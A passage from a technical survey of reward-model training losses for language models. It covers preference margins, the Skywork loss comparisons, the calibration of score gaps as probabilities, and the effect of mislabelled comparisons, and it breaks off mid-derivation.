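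The ordinal model is better at predicting the ratings themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the annotator's rating 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with hand-set margins or soft labels, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did so 48.7% of the time.

It is less clear that the ratings help with ranking. When the researchers shifted between a quarter and all of the ratings by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors in the ratings, but the results would be similar if the exact ratings contributed little to ranking accuracy.

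### Margins that the model estimates

Most preference datasets have no strength ratings, so some methods get the margin from the reward model during training. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want larger margins for pairs that the model finds hard. For every preferred response and every rejected response in a batch, including those from different prompts, they compute a cost:

cost = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 - sigmoid(score difference)).

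The similarity is the cosine similarity between the two final-layer vectors. An optimal-transport algorithm matches all the preferred responses with all the rejected ones by minimizing the total transport cost plus a small term that spreads the matches out. A pair's margin is the transport cost of its preferred response's matches.

This may not do what Li and colleagues intend. A matching that minimizes cost tends not to match a preferred response with a near-duplicate, even if that near-duplicate is the rejected response from its own pair. The margin then depends mostly on how the preferred response compares with the rest of the batch. The margins are also small. No cost exceeds 1, so the margin can't either, and the weight of a tied pair can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.73.

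With gemma-2b-it and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, APLOT averaged 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain log-sigmoid loss and 66.1% with a fixed margin of 1. Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. In the NormBT experiments, the plain loss reached 72.3% with the same base model and data from the same collection, although that run used twice as many pairs and trained all the parameters. Much of the reported 9.6-point gain over the plain loss may therefore come from a weak baseline.

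The results with a stronger base model show the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with APLOT on the Skywork preference data. It averaged 92.1% on RewardBench, compared with 92.5% for the corresponding Skywork model, which was trained with the plain loss. On RM-Bench, APLOT was ahead by 71.7% to 70.1%. Applying APLOT to the finished Skywork model raised its RewardBench average to 94.4%, but there was no control that continued training with the plain loss. Li and colleagues also used the two kinds of reward model to train a policy with PPO. The policy's average over nine benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 58.6% with an APLOT reward model and to 56.9% with the Skywork one.

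*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite. It trains reward models that score how well a language model plays a fictional character and that can still generate text. Its act-adaptive margin is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response minus the log-probability that it gives to the rejected one, so the margin is negative when the model is more likely to generate the rejected response. When the two responses have equal scores, a margin of 3 gives the pair a weight of 0.95 and a margin of -3 gives it a weight of 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model already gives the preferred response a higher probability, and largely ignores pairs where it favours the rejected one. This makes sense if many of the ignored pairs are mislabelled, and Fang and colleagues do expect noisy labels, because people disagree about what makes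 a good performance.

They report an improvement of 13 percentage points over the plain loss in agreement with human judgments, but part of this comes from extra training data that the method generates for itself. Their ablation gives the following agreement rates in per cent:

| Reward model | Knowledge consistency | Character attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| With the margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
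| With the margin and a language-modelling loss | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| With both and the generated data | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The margin accounts for six to nine points and the language-modelling loss for another four or five. The baseline is again weak, only a little better than guessing. A model with the language-modelling loss but no margin would have been useful, because that loss can help by itself. In the baseline figures that Li and colleagues quote, adding a language-modelling loss to the plain loss raised the RewardBench average from 64.5% to 66.8%.

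Fang and colleagues also tried the margin on general data, training Qwen2.5-7B on the Skywork pairs. The RewardBench average rose from 87.4% to 90.5%, mostly because reasoning rose from 88.0% to 94.8%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, the average rose from 66.8% to 68.1%, though accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 85.7% to 75.0%. Margins written by GPT-4o gave 88.2% on RewardBench and 66.2% on JudgeBench, about the same as using no margin.

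### Comparing one preference with another

People are often more consistent when comparing than when rating. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ask annotators which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The weaker pair's current score gap becomes the margin for the stronger pair, so the stronger pair's loss saturates only after its own gap exceeds the weaker pair's. Training treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker pair's gap. For stability, the margin comes from a slowly updated copy of the model and must lie between 0 and 10.

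The method would work for a separate reward model, but the experiments used DPO. In most of them, the labels came from score differences in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate the responses. The experiments used twice as many comparisons as preferences and chose the comparisons in two ways. Random sampling pairs preferences at random. Since only the stronger preference in a comparison trains the model, the strongest preferences get about four updates each, the middling ones two and the weakest almost none. Iterative sampling gives each preference two comparisons in which it is the stronger one. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over several seeds. The win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

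| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Score difference as inside margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Score difference as outside margin | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |

A fixed margin did not change accuracy, and margins that reflect the strength of the preference added less than a percentage point. Iterative sampling reached 80.0%, but not because of information about strength. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped half the comparison labels at random, which removes all the information in them, this accuracy rose slightly. They attribute this to the way the sampling favours comparisons among weak preferences. With random sampling, accuracy and win rate both fell when the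 labels became uninformative, so the comparisons did help in that case.

In a smaller test that was closer to real annotation, GPT-4.1 compared pairs of preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. It agreed with the UltraFeedback scores about which preference was stronger 75% of the time. All five methods tied on RewardBench, with averages between 73.1% and 73.8%. Compared preferences still had the higher win rate, at 62.2% against 56.9% for the score differences used as inside margins.

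So the more dependable benefit is in the text the policy writes, and it may not carry over to a separate reward model. With the β of 0.1 used here, the log-probability ratio between the two responses has to move a further 10 away from the reference model's to offset one extra point of margin. Some of the improvement in win rate could come from letting the policy move further from the reference model on the clearest preferences.

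### Eight losses on the same data

The Skywork-Reward experiments of October 2024, which supplied the earlier comparison of the log-sigmoid, hinge and squared losses, are the broadest head-to-head test that a search for this topic turned up. These are the full RewardBench results for Gemma-2-27B, in per cent:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (log-sigmoid) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
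| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on each response | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

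Liu and colleagues' table supports the claim that no alternative is clearly better than the Bradley-Terry loss, but not their stronger conclusion that Bradley-Terry is the best overall. Leaving aside the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't depend on the score gap, the average scores are all within 1.5 points of each other. Bradley-Terry's lead over temperature and focal loss comes entirely from the Chat category, and in the other three categories both equal or beat it. Chat has only 358 pairs, so a difference of 1.5 points there amounts to five or six pairs. Most of the differences in the averages are also no larger than the chance variation between single runs in the NormBT experiments.

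Among the reshaped log-sigmoid losses, only the tempered log has a result that may be meaningful. It has the best Chat score in the table but scores four points below Bradley-Terry on Chat Hard, which contains questions with tempting wrong answers. The training data include about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, in which the rejected response looks good but contains a specific error. A model is likely to misrank many of these pairs at first, and it would learn less from them under a loss that gives less weight to badly misranked pairs.

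The training data leave little room for a more elaborate loss to help. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from the synthetic Magpie datasets, where another reward model scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, which removes most close comparisons. The safety data include only pairs that an earlier version of the Skywork reward model already ranked correctly, so they may suit the standard loss better than the other losses.

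Changing the data made far more difference than changing the loss. The same Gemma model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss each time, scored 88.1% when trained on an existing mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6% on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues selected from, and 93.8% on the pairs they selected.

Contamination is also a problem, because about 5,000 prompts in the training data overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues removed them and retrained the Bradley-Terry model, its average score unexpectedly rose, from 93.8% to 94.3%. They suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. Removing a few thousand pairs changed the score by as much as choosing between the Bradley-Terry and hinge losses did.

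### Plain Bradley-Terry on 26 million pairs

For its next series of reward models, the team kept the plain loss and worked only on the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on a curated subset of 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter model from this series averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks, against 71.2% for the earlier Gemma-2-27B model trained on the decontaminated data. On RewardBench alone, the new model scored slightly lower, at 93.7% against 94.3%. Losses that tie on RewardBench could therefore still differ on other benchmarks, and the 2024 comparison would not have shown the difference.

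Part of the curation resembles a weighting scheme. Human annotators verified a set of "gold" pairs, which the current reward model then ranked. For each gold pair the model misranked, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from a pool of existing but unverified preference pairs, and language models judged them afresh. For each pair the model ranked correctly, the system fetched 8 × (1 - p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct ranking and 1 - p is the pair's weight under log-sigmoid loss. Focal loss gives more weight to the few pairs the model handles poorly, whereas this system adds new pairs similar to them, which gives the model more to learn from.

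In the 2025 work, Liu and colleagues also compared the original Gemma-2-27B reward model with later versions by other teams, and found that every version with a modified loss had a lower average score. They caution that this may not hold for other model families. The versions probably differed in more than the loss, so the comparison is weak evidence against any particular loss design.

### Why some margins seem to help

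None of the losses in the Skywork comparison used information about how strong a preference was, so its results don't contradict the papers on adaptive margins. They are evidence against reshaping the loss curve for all pairs at once. Margins based on ratings need to be tested separately against the plain loss, and the few results available are unimpressive. In the NormBT study, for example, these margins made no difference beyond the noise.

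The strength of the baseline explains much of the remaining variation in results. On RewardBench, the estimated margins added almost ten points to a baseline of 64.5%, three points to one of 87.4%, and nothing to one of 92.5%. An inside margin raises the weight of every correctly ranked pair, which can help a model with too little training or too low a learning rate improve more in the same number of steps. Li and colleagues report much faster convergence, with validation accuracy above 90% in less than half an epoch. A well-tuned baseline would benefit less from the added weight.

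It is also suspicious that opposite rules both seem to work. APLOT aims to give larger margins to pairs that the model finds hard, while the act-adaptive margin gives them to pairs that it finds easy. Each rule could suit its own data, since Fang and colleagues work with noisier labels. But the gains may equally come from something the methods share, such as later saturation, or from other components added with the margins.

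A small experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing, over several seeds, training with the estimated margins, with the same margins shuffled at random among the pairs, and with a tuned plain loss. If the shuffled margins did as well as the estimated ones, the information in the estimated margins would be irrelevant. Chittepu and colleagues came closest to this test when they tried random labels, and their results were mixed. The information mattered for one way of sampling the comparisons, but the largest gain in accuracy remained without it.

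## Which losses give scores that can be read as probabilities

The gap between two responses' scores can be read as the share of people who prefer one response to the other under the log-sigmoid loss, but not under the hinge loss. This is because the two losses handle disagreement between people in different ways.

### One pair that 70% of people prefer

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the dataset contains many votes on this pair. Let d be A's score minus B's. A vote for A then contributes loss(d) and a vote for B contributes loss(-d), so the expected loss is

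0.7 × loss(d) + 0.3 × loss(-d).

The votes for A widen the gap with a combined push of 0.7 × w(d), and the votes for B narrow it with 0.3 × w(-d). The gap settles where the two pushes are equal:

w(d) / w(-d) = 0.3 / 0.7.

For the log-sigmoid loss, the ratio on the left is e^(-d), so d is log(7/3), or 0.85, and sigmoid(0.85) gives back the original 70%. The table shows the same calculation for the other losses, and for a pair in which 90% of people prefer the same response. For losses with a target or margin, that value is set to 1.

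| Loss | Best gap at 70% | Best gap at 90% | Share of people, from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1 / (1 + e^(-d)) |
| Savage | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1 / (1 + e^(-d)) |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1 / (1 + e^(-2d)) |
| Squared | 0.4 | 0.8 | (1 + d) / 2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | majority only |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | majority only |
| Linear | as large as possible | as large as possible | majority only |
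| Sigmoid | as large as possible | as large as possible | majority only |

Under the hinge loss, every vote, for A or B, has full weight until the gap reaches 1, so a majority for A widens the gap to 1 whether the split is 0.7 to 0.3 or 0.51 to 0.49. Beyond 1, the votes for A have no weight and the votes for B narrow the gap. The best gap is therefore exactly 1 for any majority short of unanimity.

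Under a symmetric loss, the two kinds of vote have equal weights at every gap, so the minority's push never catches up. If loss(d) and loss(-d) add up to K, the expected loss becomes

0.3 × K + 0.4 × loss(d).

The size of the majority affects only the multiplier, 0.4, not the gap at which the loss is lowest. The sigmoid loss is a familiar case, because minimizing it maximizes the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. Lambert warns that this differs from maximizing the average log-probability. For the 70% pair, the average probability is highest when the model is certain of A, while the average log-probability is highest when the model gives A a probability of 70%.

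A loss can therefore recover the share of people who prefer a response only if the weight of the agreeing votes falls steadily relative to that of the dissenting votes as the gap grows. Losses usually do this by saturating on well-ranked pairs, but the exponential loss also does it by giving dissenting votes more and more weight. A loss can also saturate on both sides and still recover the share. The Savage loss does so because its weight falls faster for well-ranked pairs than for equally misranked ones.

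Representation distance does not affect this balance. Votes for A and votes for B push along the same gap gradient in opposite directions, so the gradient's length cancels out. NormBT's multiplier also cancels because it is the same for both kinds of vote. This assumes the model can set the pair's gap freely, but in a real network, training on other pairs also moves the gap.

### Using the right formula

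Each loss needs its own formula for turning gaps into percentages. After training with the exponential or squared loss, the ordinary sigmoid gives 60% for the 70% pair. With focal loss at γ = 2, the best gap is 0.32, which the sigmoid turns into 58%. With a log-sigmoid loss and an inside margin of 3, the best gap is 3.29, which becomes 96%. Using the right formula for each loss corrects these errors. But if the margin depends on annotators' ratings, no single formula works for unrated pairs. The ordinal model with learned thresholds avoids this problem because it predicts the ratings themselves.

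Even when a formula exists for converting score gaps into probabilities, it can be of little use. With a margin of 1 and a scale of 10, the log-sigmoid loss is close to a hinge. The gap that minimizes the average loss is 0.93 for a 60% majority, 1.03 for 70% and 1.46 for 99%. An error of 0.1 in the gap, which would hardly matter under the plain log-sigmoid loss, is therefore enough to confuse 60% with 70%.

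### Right order and right probabilities

Statisticians call a loss classification-calibrated if the score gap that minimizes expected loss always favors the response most people prefer. The loss also allows class-probability estimation if the size of that majority can be computed from the gap. Despite its name, classification calibration doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities.

Nishimori and colleagues list the logistic (log-sigmoid), squared and exponential losses as suitable for class-probability estimation, and the hinge, sigmoid, linear and ramp losses as unsuitable. No symmetric loss is suitable, for the reason given above. All seven listed losses are classification-calibrated, which is a weaker property.

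They then prove two theorems about what the weaker property guarantees. The first assumes that most people prefer the response with the higher true reward and that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Under these assumptions, a reward model that minimizes a classification-calibrated loss ranks all responses in the true order. The second theorem shows that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the policy that maximizes the learned reward under a KL penalty has a higher expected true reward than the reference model. But it may improve by much less than a policy trained on the true rewards.

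The proof of the first theorem has a gap because it assumes that each pair's score difference can be optimized independently. But the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that 65% prefer A to C. If the three pairs are equally common, the total expected hinge loss is lowest when A and B have the same score and C is 1 point below them. The scores then don't reflect the preference for A over B, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

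The log-sigmoid loss has no such conflict in this example, because its best gap is the log-odds, and under the Bradley-Terry model log-odds add up just as scores do. The squared loss has a mild version of the problem. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 84% prefer A to C. The best scores under the squared loss instead imply 68% for each of the first two pairs and 86% for the third. If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, scores trained with the log-sigmoid loss cannot match every percentage either.

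### Learning a probability from one vote

The examples so far assume many votes on each pair, but most preference datasets have only one vote per pair. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), a position paper on classifiers, argues that the spread of annotators' votes is a far better estimate of the true probabilities than any single vote. For the 70% pair, a single vote gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%, with a typical error of 46 percentage points. Ten votes reduce this to about 14 points.

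A reward model can still learn the right probability from single votes if it pools similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit for a network trained with the log-sigmoid loss on fixed embeddings (vectors that represent the responses). The error in its predicted probabilities tends to zero as the number of pairs n grows, provided the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks as

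n^(-k / (k + d_emb)),

where k depends on how smooth and regular the true preference probabilities are and d_emb is the number of coordinates in an embedding. With k = 4 and 2,048 coordinates, ten times as much data lowers this term by only about 0.4%. The theorem shows that sparse comparisons are no obstacle in principle, but it can't explain good calibration at realistic dataset sizes.

In practice, a network that memorizes single votes instead of pooling them becomes overconfident, because its gaps keep growing.

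*Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that training on the majority vote is standard practice when a dataset has several annotators. With five voters, a response that 70% of people prefer wins the majority 84% of the time. A log-sigmoid reward model trained on majority votes would therefore settle at a score gap of 1.64, which corresponds to 84%, instead of 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. The 84% correctly predicts how a panel of five would vote, but it overstates how many individuals agree. Keeping all five votes as separate labels would avoid this.

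### Calibration in real reward models

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the share of those predictions that came true, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight. With preference pairs, this comparison is meaningless if the evaluator always lists the preferred response first, because the first response then wins every time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, solves this by including each pair in both orders.

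In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared reward models' score gaps with human choices. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. These tests used held-out data similar to the training data.

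*RewardUQ* tests calibration on less familiar data. The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The calibration error stayed below 0.1, meaning that predictions were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The smaller models made many predictions near 50%, and their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident. Calibration is probably worse in ordinary practice, because the researchers had first discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on UltraFeedback. All the models used the log-sigmoid loss, some with added penalties, so the results don't show whether other losses give calibrated scores.

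RewardBench also scores models against a single correct answer for each pair, not against the level of agreement among people, so a good model should be nearly certain of many pairs. A model that correctly predicted that 70% of people prefer the correct answer would look underconfident on such a pair. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. The single correct answers may explain part of this correlation, since a more accurate model has better grounds for confidence.

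Thies and colleagues also explain how averages can hide errors. A weather model might forecast a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day, when it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. Averaged over all the days, the forecast looks right. A reward model could likewise be underconfident about code and overconfident about chat, and still have a calibration error of zero. Good calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee good calibration on full rankings of several responses.

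Calibration error is also a weaker measure where people disagree, because there may be no single correct label to compare with. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which studies classifiers in general, still uses calibration error but compares predictions with a label drawn at random from the annotators' votes. It also uses the log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), both of which are lowest on average when the prediction matches the true distribution of votes. The same approach is easy to apply to preference data, because a calibrated reward model should predict the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other.

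### No direct comparison of the losses

A search in early December 2026 found no study comparing the calibration errors of reward models trained with the log-sigmoid, hinge, squared and linear losses. The case for the log-sigmoid loss on calibration is therefore based only on theory and on measurements of log-sigmoid models.

The closest experiment is in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained 60 small reward models with five objectives. All five are based on the log-sigmoid loss, and they include NormBT, APLOT and Hong and colleagues' score penalty. Some models trained on ordinary labels. Others trained, as Apple's did, on soft targets, which give a desired probability for each pair. Softer targets should shrink the gap between the two scores in a pair.

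They did. The average gap was between 7% and 22% smaller than with ordinary labels, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

The gaps also depended on which pairs had the softer targets. With the plain log-sigmoid loss, the models kept 90% of the average gap when each target stayed with its own pair, but 82% when Lin and colleagues shuffled the same targets among pairs from the same source. This is probably because the original targets followed patterns in the responses that the network could learn, whereas the shuffled ones were closer to noise. It would be informative to repeat the test with a hinge model.

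### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A developer can often improve calibration without retraining the reward model. Temperature scaling divides every gap by a constant T, chosen to minimize the log-sigmoid loss on held-out pairs. The earlier model ranked 70% of held-out pairs correctly, but its confidence was 98% once its gaps had quadrupled to 4. Dividing those gaps by 4.7 lowers the confidence to 70% without changing the order of any pair.

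One constant can correct only the overall scale, so it can't raise confidence on one kind of pair while lowering it on another. It also can't recover information that the training loss has discarded. If a hinge model gives 60% and 90% preferences the same gap, every formula based on the gap will give them the same probability. Real hinge models don't fully reach this ideal, so their gaps may still carry some information about the size of the majority, but the loss does nothing to preserve it.

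Calibration also depends on the held-out labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) takes image classifiers whose temperature was fitted to single hard labels and compares their predictions with the full spread of human answers, about 51 per image. It argues that a model which is highly confident when annotators are evenly split isn't calibrated in any meaningful sense, even if it picks the majority's answer. Fitting a reward model's temperature to majority votes would cause the same fault, pushing its prediction for the 70% pair toward 84%, as in the panel of five.

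### Near-certain preferences are fragile

Even a well-calibrated reward model can be unreliable when it has to infer the preference between two responses from other comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies three responses, i, j and k. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people prefer i to j equal the odds of i over k times the odds of k over j.

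In the paper's example, 99% of people in the data prefer i to k and 2% prefer k to j, which implies that 67% prefer i to j. If two training runs instead learn 99.99% and 98.01% for the first preference, and both learn 2% for the second, the first model predicts that 99.5% of people prefer i to j and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of about two percentage points in one learned preference therefore changes another by almost fifty.

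This happens because the sigmoid is flat near certainty. Raising the preference from 98.01% to 99.99% increases the score gap from 3.9 to 9.2, and the gap between i and j changes by the same 5.3 points. At the values in the data, the inferred probability changes about 22 times as fast as the 99% preference.

Saturation makes such errors hard to correct. At these gaps, only the rare votes for the lower-scored response affect training much, so training does little to settle whether the gap should be 4 or 9. By the Fisher information formula that Shen and colleagues use, a comparison with a predicted probability of 99% gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the score gap as one at 50%.

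In the example, i and j are both much better than k, and the model compares two good responses by how strongly each is preferred to a poor one. This problem is likely with datasets that pair the best of several responses with the worst, because best-of-N sampling later uses the reward model to choose among the good ones. Xu and Kankanhalli analyse only the preference model, whereas a trained network can also use the text of i and j to compare them. Still, the obvious remedy is to collect some direct comparisons between good responses.

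### The probability of what?

A calibrated score gap gives the probability that one response wins a comparison, not the probability that either response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that a single score can't be read as a probability, because its zero point is arbitrary. A developer who wants to reject answers that are probably wrong needs a separate step that maps scores to rates of correctness.

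*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage it can do to confuse an outcome's chance of winning a comparison with its chance of happening. The model in the paper is a language model that predicts the outcome of a robot's push, not a reward model. A judge compares two possible outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened, and Bradley-Terry training treats the winners as more probable.

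To see the flaw, suppose an object stops at position 1 or position 3 with equal probability, and never at position 2. If the position closer to where the object stops wins each comparison, position 2 beats position 1 whenever the object stops at 3, which is half the time. It also beats position 3 half the time, and positions 1 and 3 beat each other equally often. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three positions a probability of one third, even though the object never stops at position 2.

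In the robot experiment, training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulations of a given push, even though the judge was always truthful. Shi and colleagues calculated the minimum of the loss before training and found that it predicted where the model would end up, so more comparisons wouldn't have helped. The log-sigmoid loss had fitted the win rates, as it should, but the planner needed different probabilities.

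Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO's scores calibrated when they are on the same scale as the true rewards. A known weakness of DPO is that the preferred response's probability can fall during training, as long as the rejected response's falls faster. *Cal-DPO* addresses this by adding two squared terms to the log-sigmoid loss. One pulls the preferred response's log-probability ratio towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls the rejected response's towards -1/(2β).

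The targets are the same for every recorded preference, however many people would agree with it. With β = 0.1, the targets for the preferred and rejected responses are 10 apart, a gap that the ordinary sigmoid would map to a probability close to 1. Xiao and colleagues report better results than DPO on several reasoning benchmarks, which is evidence that controlling each response's score helps but doesn't show that the preference probabilities are more accurate.

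### When order is enough

Best-of-N sampling with one reward model depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model is equally likely to write either, and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. With the ideal log-sigmoid gap, the best policy writes A as often as people prefer it, so 70% of the time for a 70% preference and 51% for a 51% preference. With the ideal hinge gap of 1, it writes A 73% of the time whether 70% or 51% of people prefer A.

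The size of the gaps matters again when a developer adds up several rewards. Suppose 70% of people find A more helpful and 90% find B safer. Ideal log-sigmoid scores give A a lead of 0.85 on helpfulness and B a lead of 2.20 on safety, so B has the higher total. Under the hinge loss, both leads are 1 and the totals are tied. But calibration doesn't settle how much each quality should count, because people may nearly all agree about a trivial spelling mistake and be divided on a serious risk.

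Fixed thresholds also depend on calibration. If a system refers a pair to a human whenever the predicted majority is below 75%, inflated gaps would make it refer too few pairs. Shi and colleagues measured this kind of effect in their robot task, where the planner rejects a push if the predicted chance of a hazard is too high. When the planner kept the threshold chosen before the Bradley-Terry training, its utility per decision was 3.2 percentage points lower than with a model trained on the same comparisons using a likelihood that accounted for the judge's rule. Choosing a new threshold eliminated this difference, so the model still ranked the risks usefully, but choosing it required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

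Calibrated probabilities are less useful for deciding which pairs need more votes. A prediction of 50% may mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has seen too little data. The methods in *RewardUQ* distinguish these cases by estimating a range for each score, for example from how much the scores of several reward models differ. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, each give or take 0.3, the gap is between 0.4 and 1.6, and the predicted share of people who prefer A is between 60% and 83%. A wide range suggests that more votes would help. If the range is narrow and centred on 50%, people probably are evenly divided, and more votes would mostly confirm it.

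## How mislabelled comparisons affect each loss

Once a reward model ranks most pairs correctly, a pair with a reversed label has a large negative score gap, just like a pair that the model has badly misjudged. The log-sigmoid and hinge losses give both kinds of pair full weight, or nearly so. Suppose someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, and the model scores the truly better response higher by the same amount in every pair. If the gap gradients are equally large, the mislabelled pairs have these percentages of the total weight:

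| Lead of the better response | Log-sigmoid | Hinge (m = 1) | Exponential | Linear or sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 65 | 20 |
| 2 | 65 | 100 | 93 | 20 |
| 4 | 93 | 100 | almost 100 | 20 |

As in the earlier example with ten reversed labels in a hundred, the scores under the log-sigmoid loss stop growing once the wrong labels have half the weight. With a fifth of the labels wrong, this happens at a lead of about 1.4. Under the linear and sigmoid losses, the wrong labels never have more than a fifth of the weight, because these losses are symmetric and give gaps of d and -d the same weight.

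### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the error rate in preference data are high but rough. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise, whether people or language models did the labelling. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise rate above 25% in Anthropic HH, a widely used public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses.

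InstructGPT's training labelers disagreed with each other on 27.4% of comparisons. That figure includes real differences of opinion as well as mistakes, so it is not an error rate. Even if every comparison had a right answer and each labeler independently missed it with probability ε, two labelers would disagree with probability 2ε(1 - ε), and a 27.4% disagreement rate would imply an error rate of only about 16%.

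### Why random flips cancel under a symmetric loss

Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a label is the reverse of the true one, and assume that it is the same for every pair. Let d be the gap with the truly better response first, and let R be a model's average loss on the true labels. A flipped label changes d to -d, so the expected loss on the noisy labels is

noisy loss = (1 - ε) × average of loss(d) + ε × average of loss(-d).

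For a symmetric loss, loss(-d) = K - loss(d), where K is a constant, so

noisy loss = (1 - ε)R + ε(K - R) = (1 - 2ε)R + εK.

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 - 2ε is positive, so whichever of two models has the lower loss on the true labels also has the lower expected loss on the noisy ones. The same model therefore minimizes both. This holds for any network and doesn't require knowing ε. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Manwani and Sastry with showing that symmetry is sufficient. They proved that symmetry is also necessary if flips must never change which of any two models has the lower loss, including models that give random scores.

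The cancellation is easy to see for a linear loss on fixed features. A flip reverses the sign of a pair's feature difference, so the average difference shrinks from δ_mean to (1 - 2ε)δ_mean but keeps its direction. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random flips can ruin a linear model trained with losses like the log-sigmoid and hinge, and van Rooyen and colleagues start from that theorem. In a version of the theorem's dataset, a quarter of the pairs have the feature difference (1, 0), a quarter (0.05, 0.25) and half (0.05, -0.05). Without flips, the hinge and log-sigmoid losses both lead to a head that ranks every pair correctly. With 10% flips, the best head under the hinge loss gives the last group a gap of -0.14, and the best head under the log-sigmoid loss gives it -0.03, so both misrank half the data. The linear loss ranks every pair correctly with or without the flips. This is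 the reverse of the earlier example with similar numbers, in which the linear loss failed on correct labels.

Both failures depend on the head having too little freedom. van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that if the model can fit any pattern of scores, every classification-calibrated loss picks the right winner in spite of uniform flips. For the log-sigmoid loss, Liang and colleagues give the size of the distortion. If a fraction P of people prefer a response, the model learns

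P + (1 - 2P)ε

instead of P. With 20% flips, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 but stays positive. So with unlimited data and a flexible model, flips damage the calibration of a log-sigmoid model more than its ranking.

The squared loss resists flips without being symmetric. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

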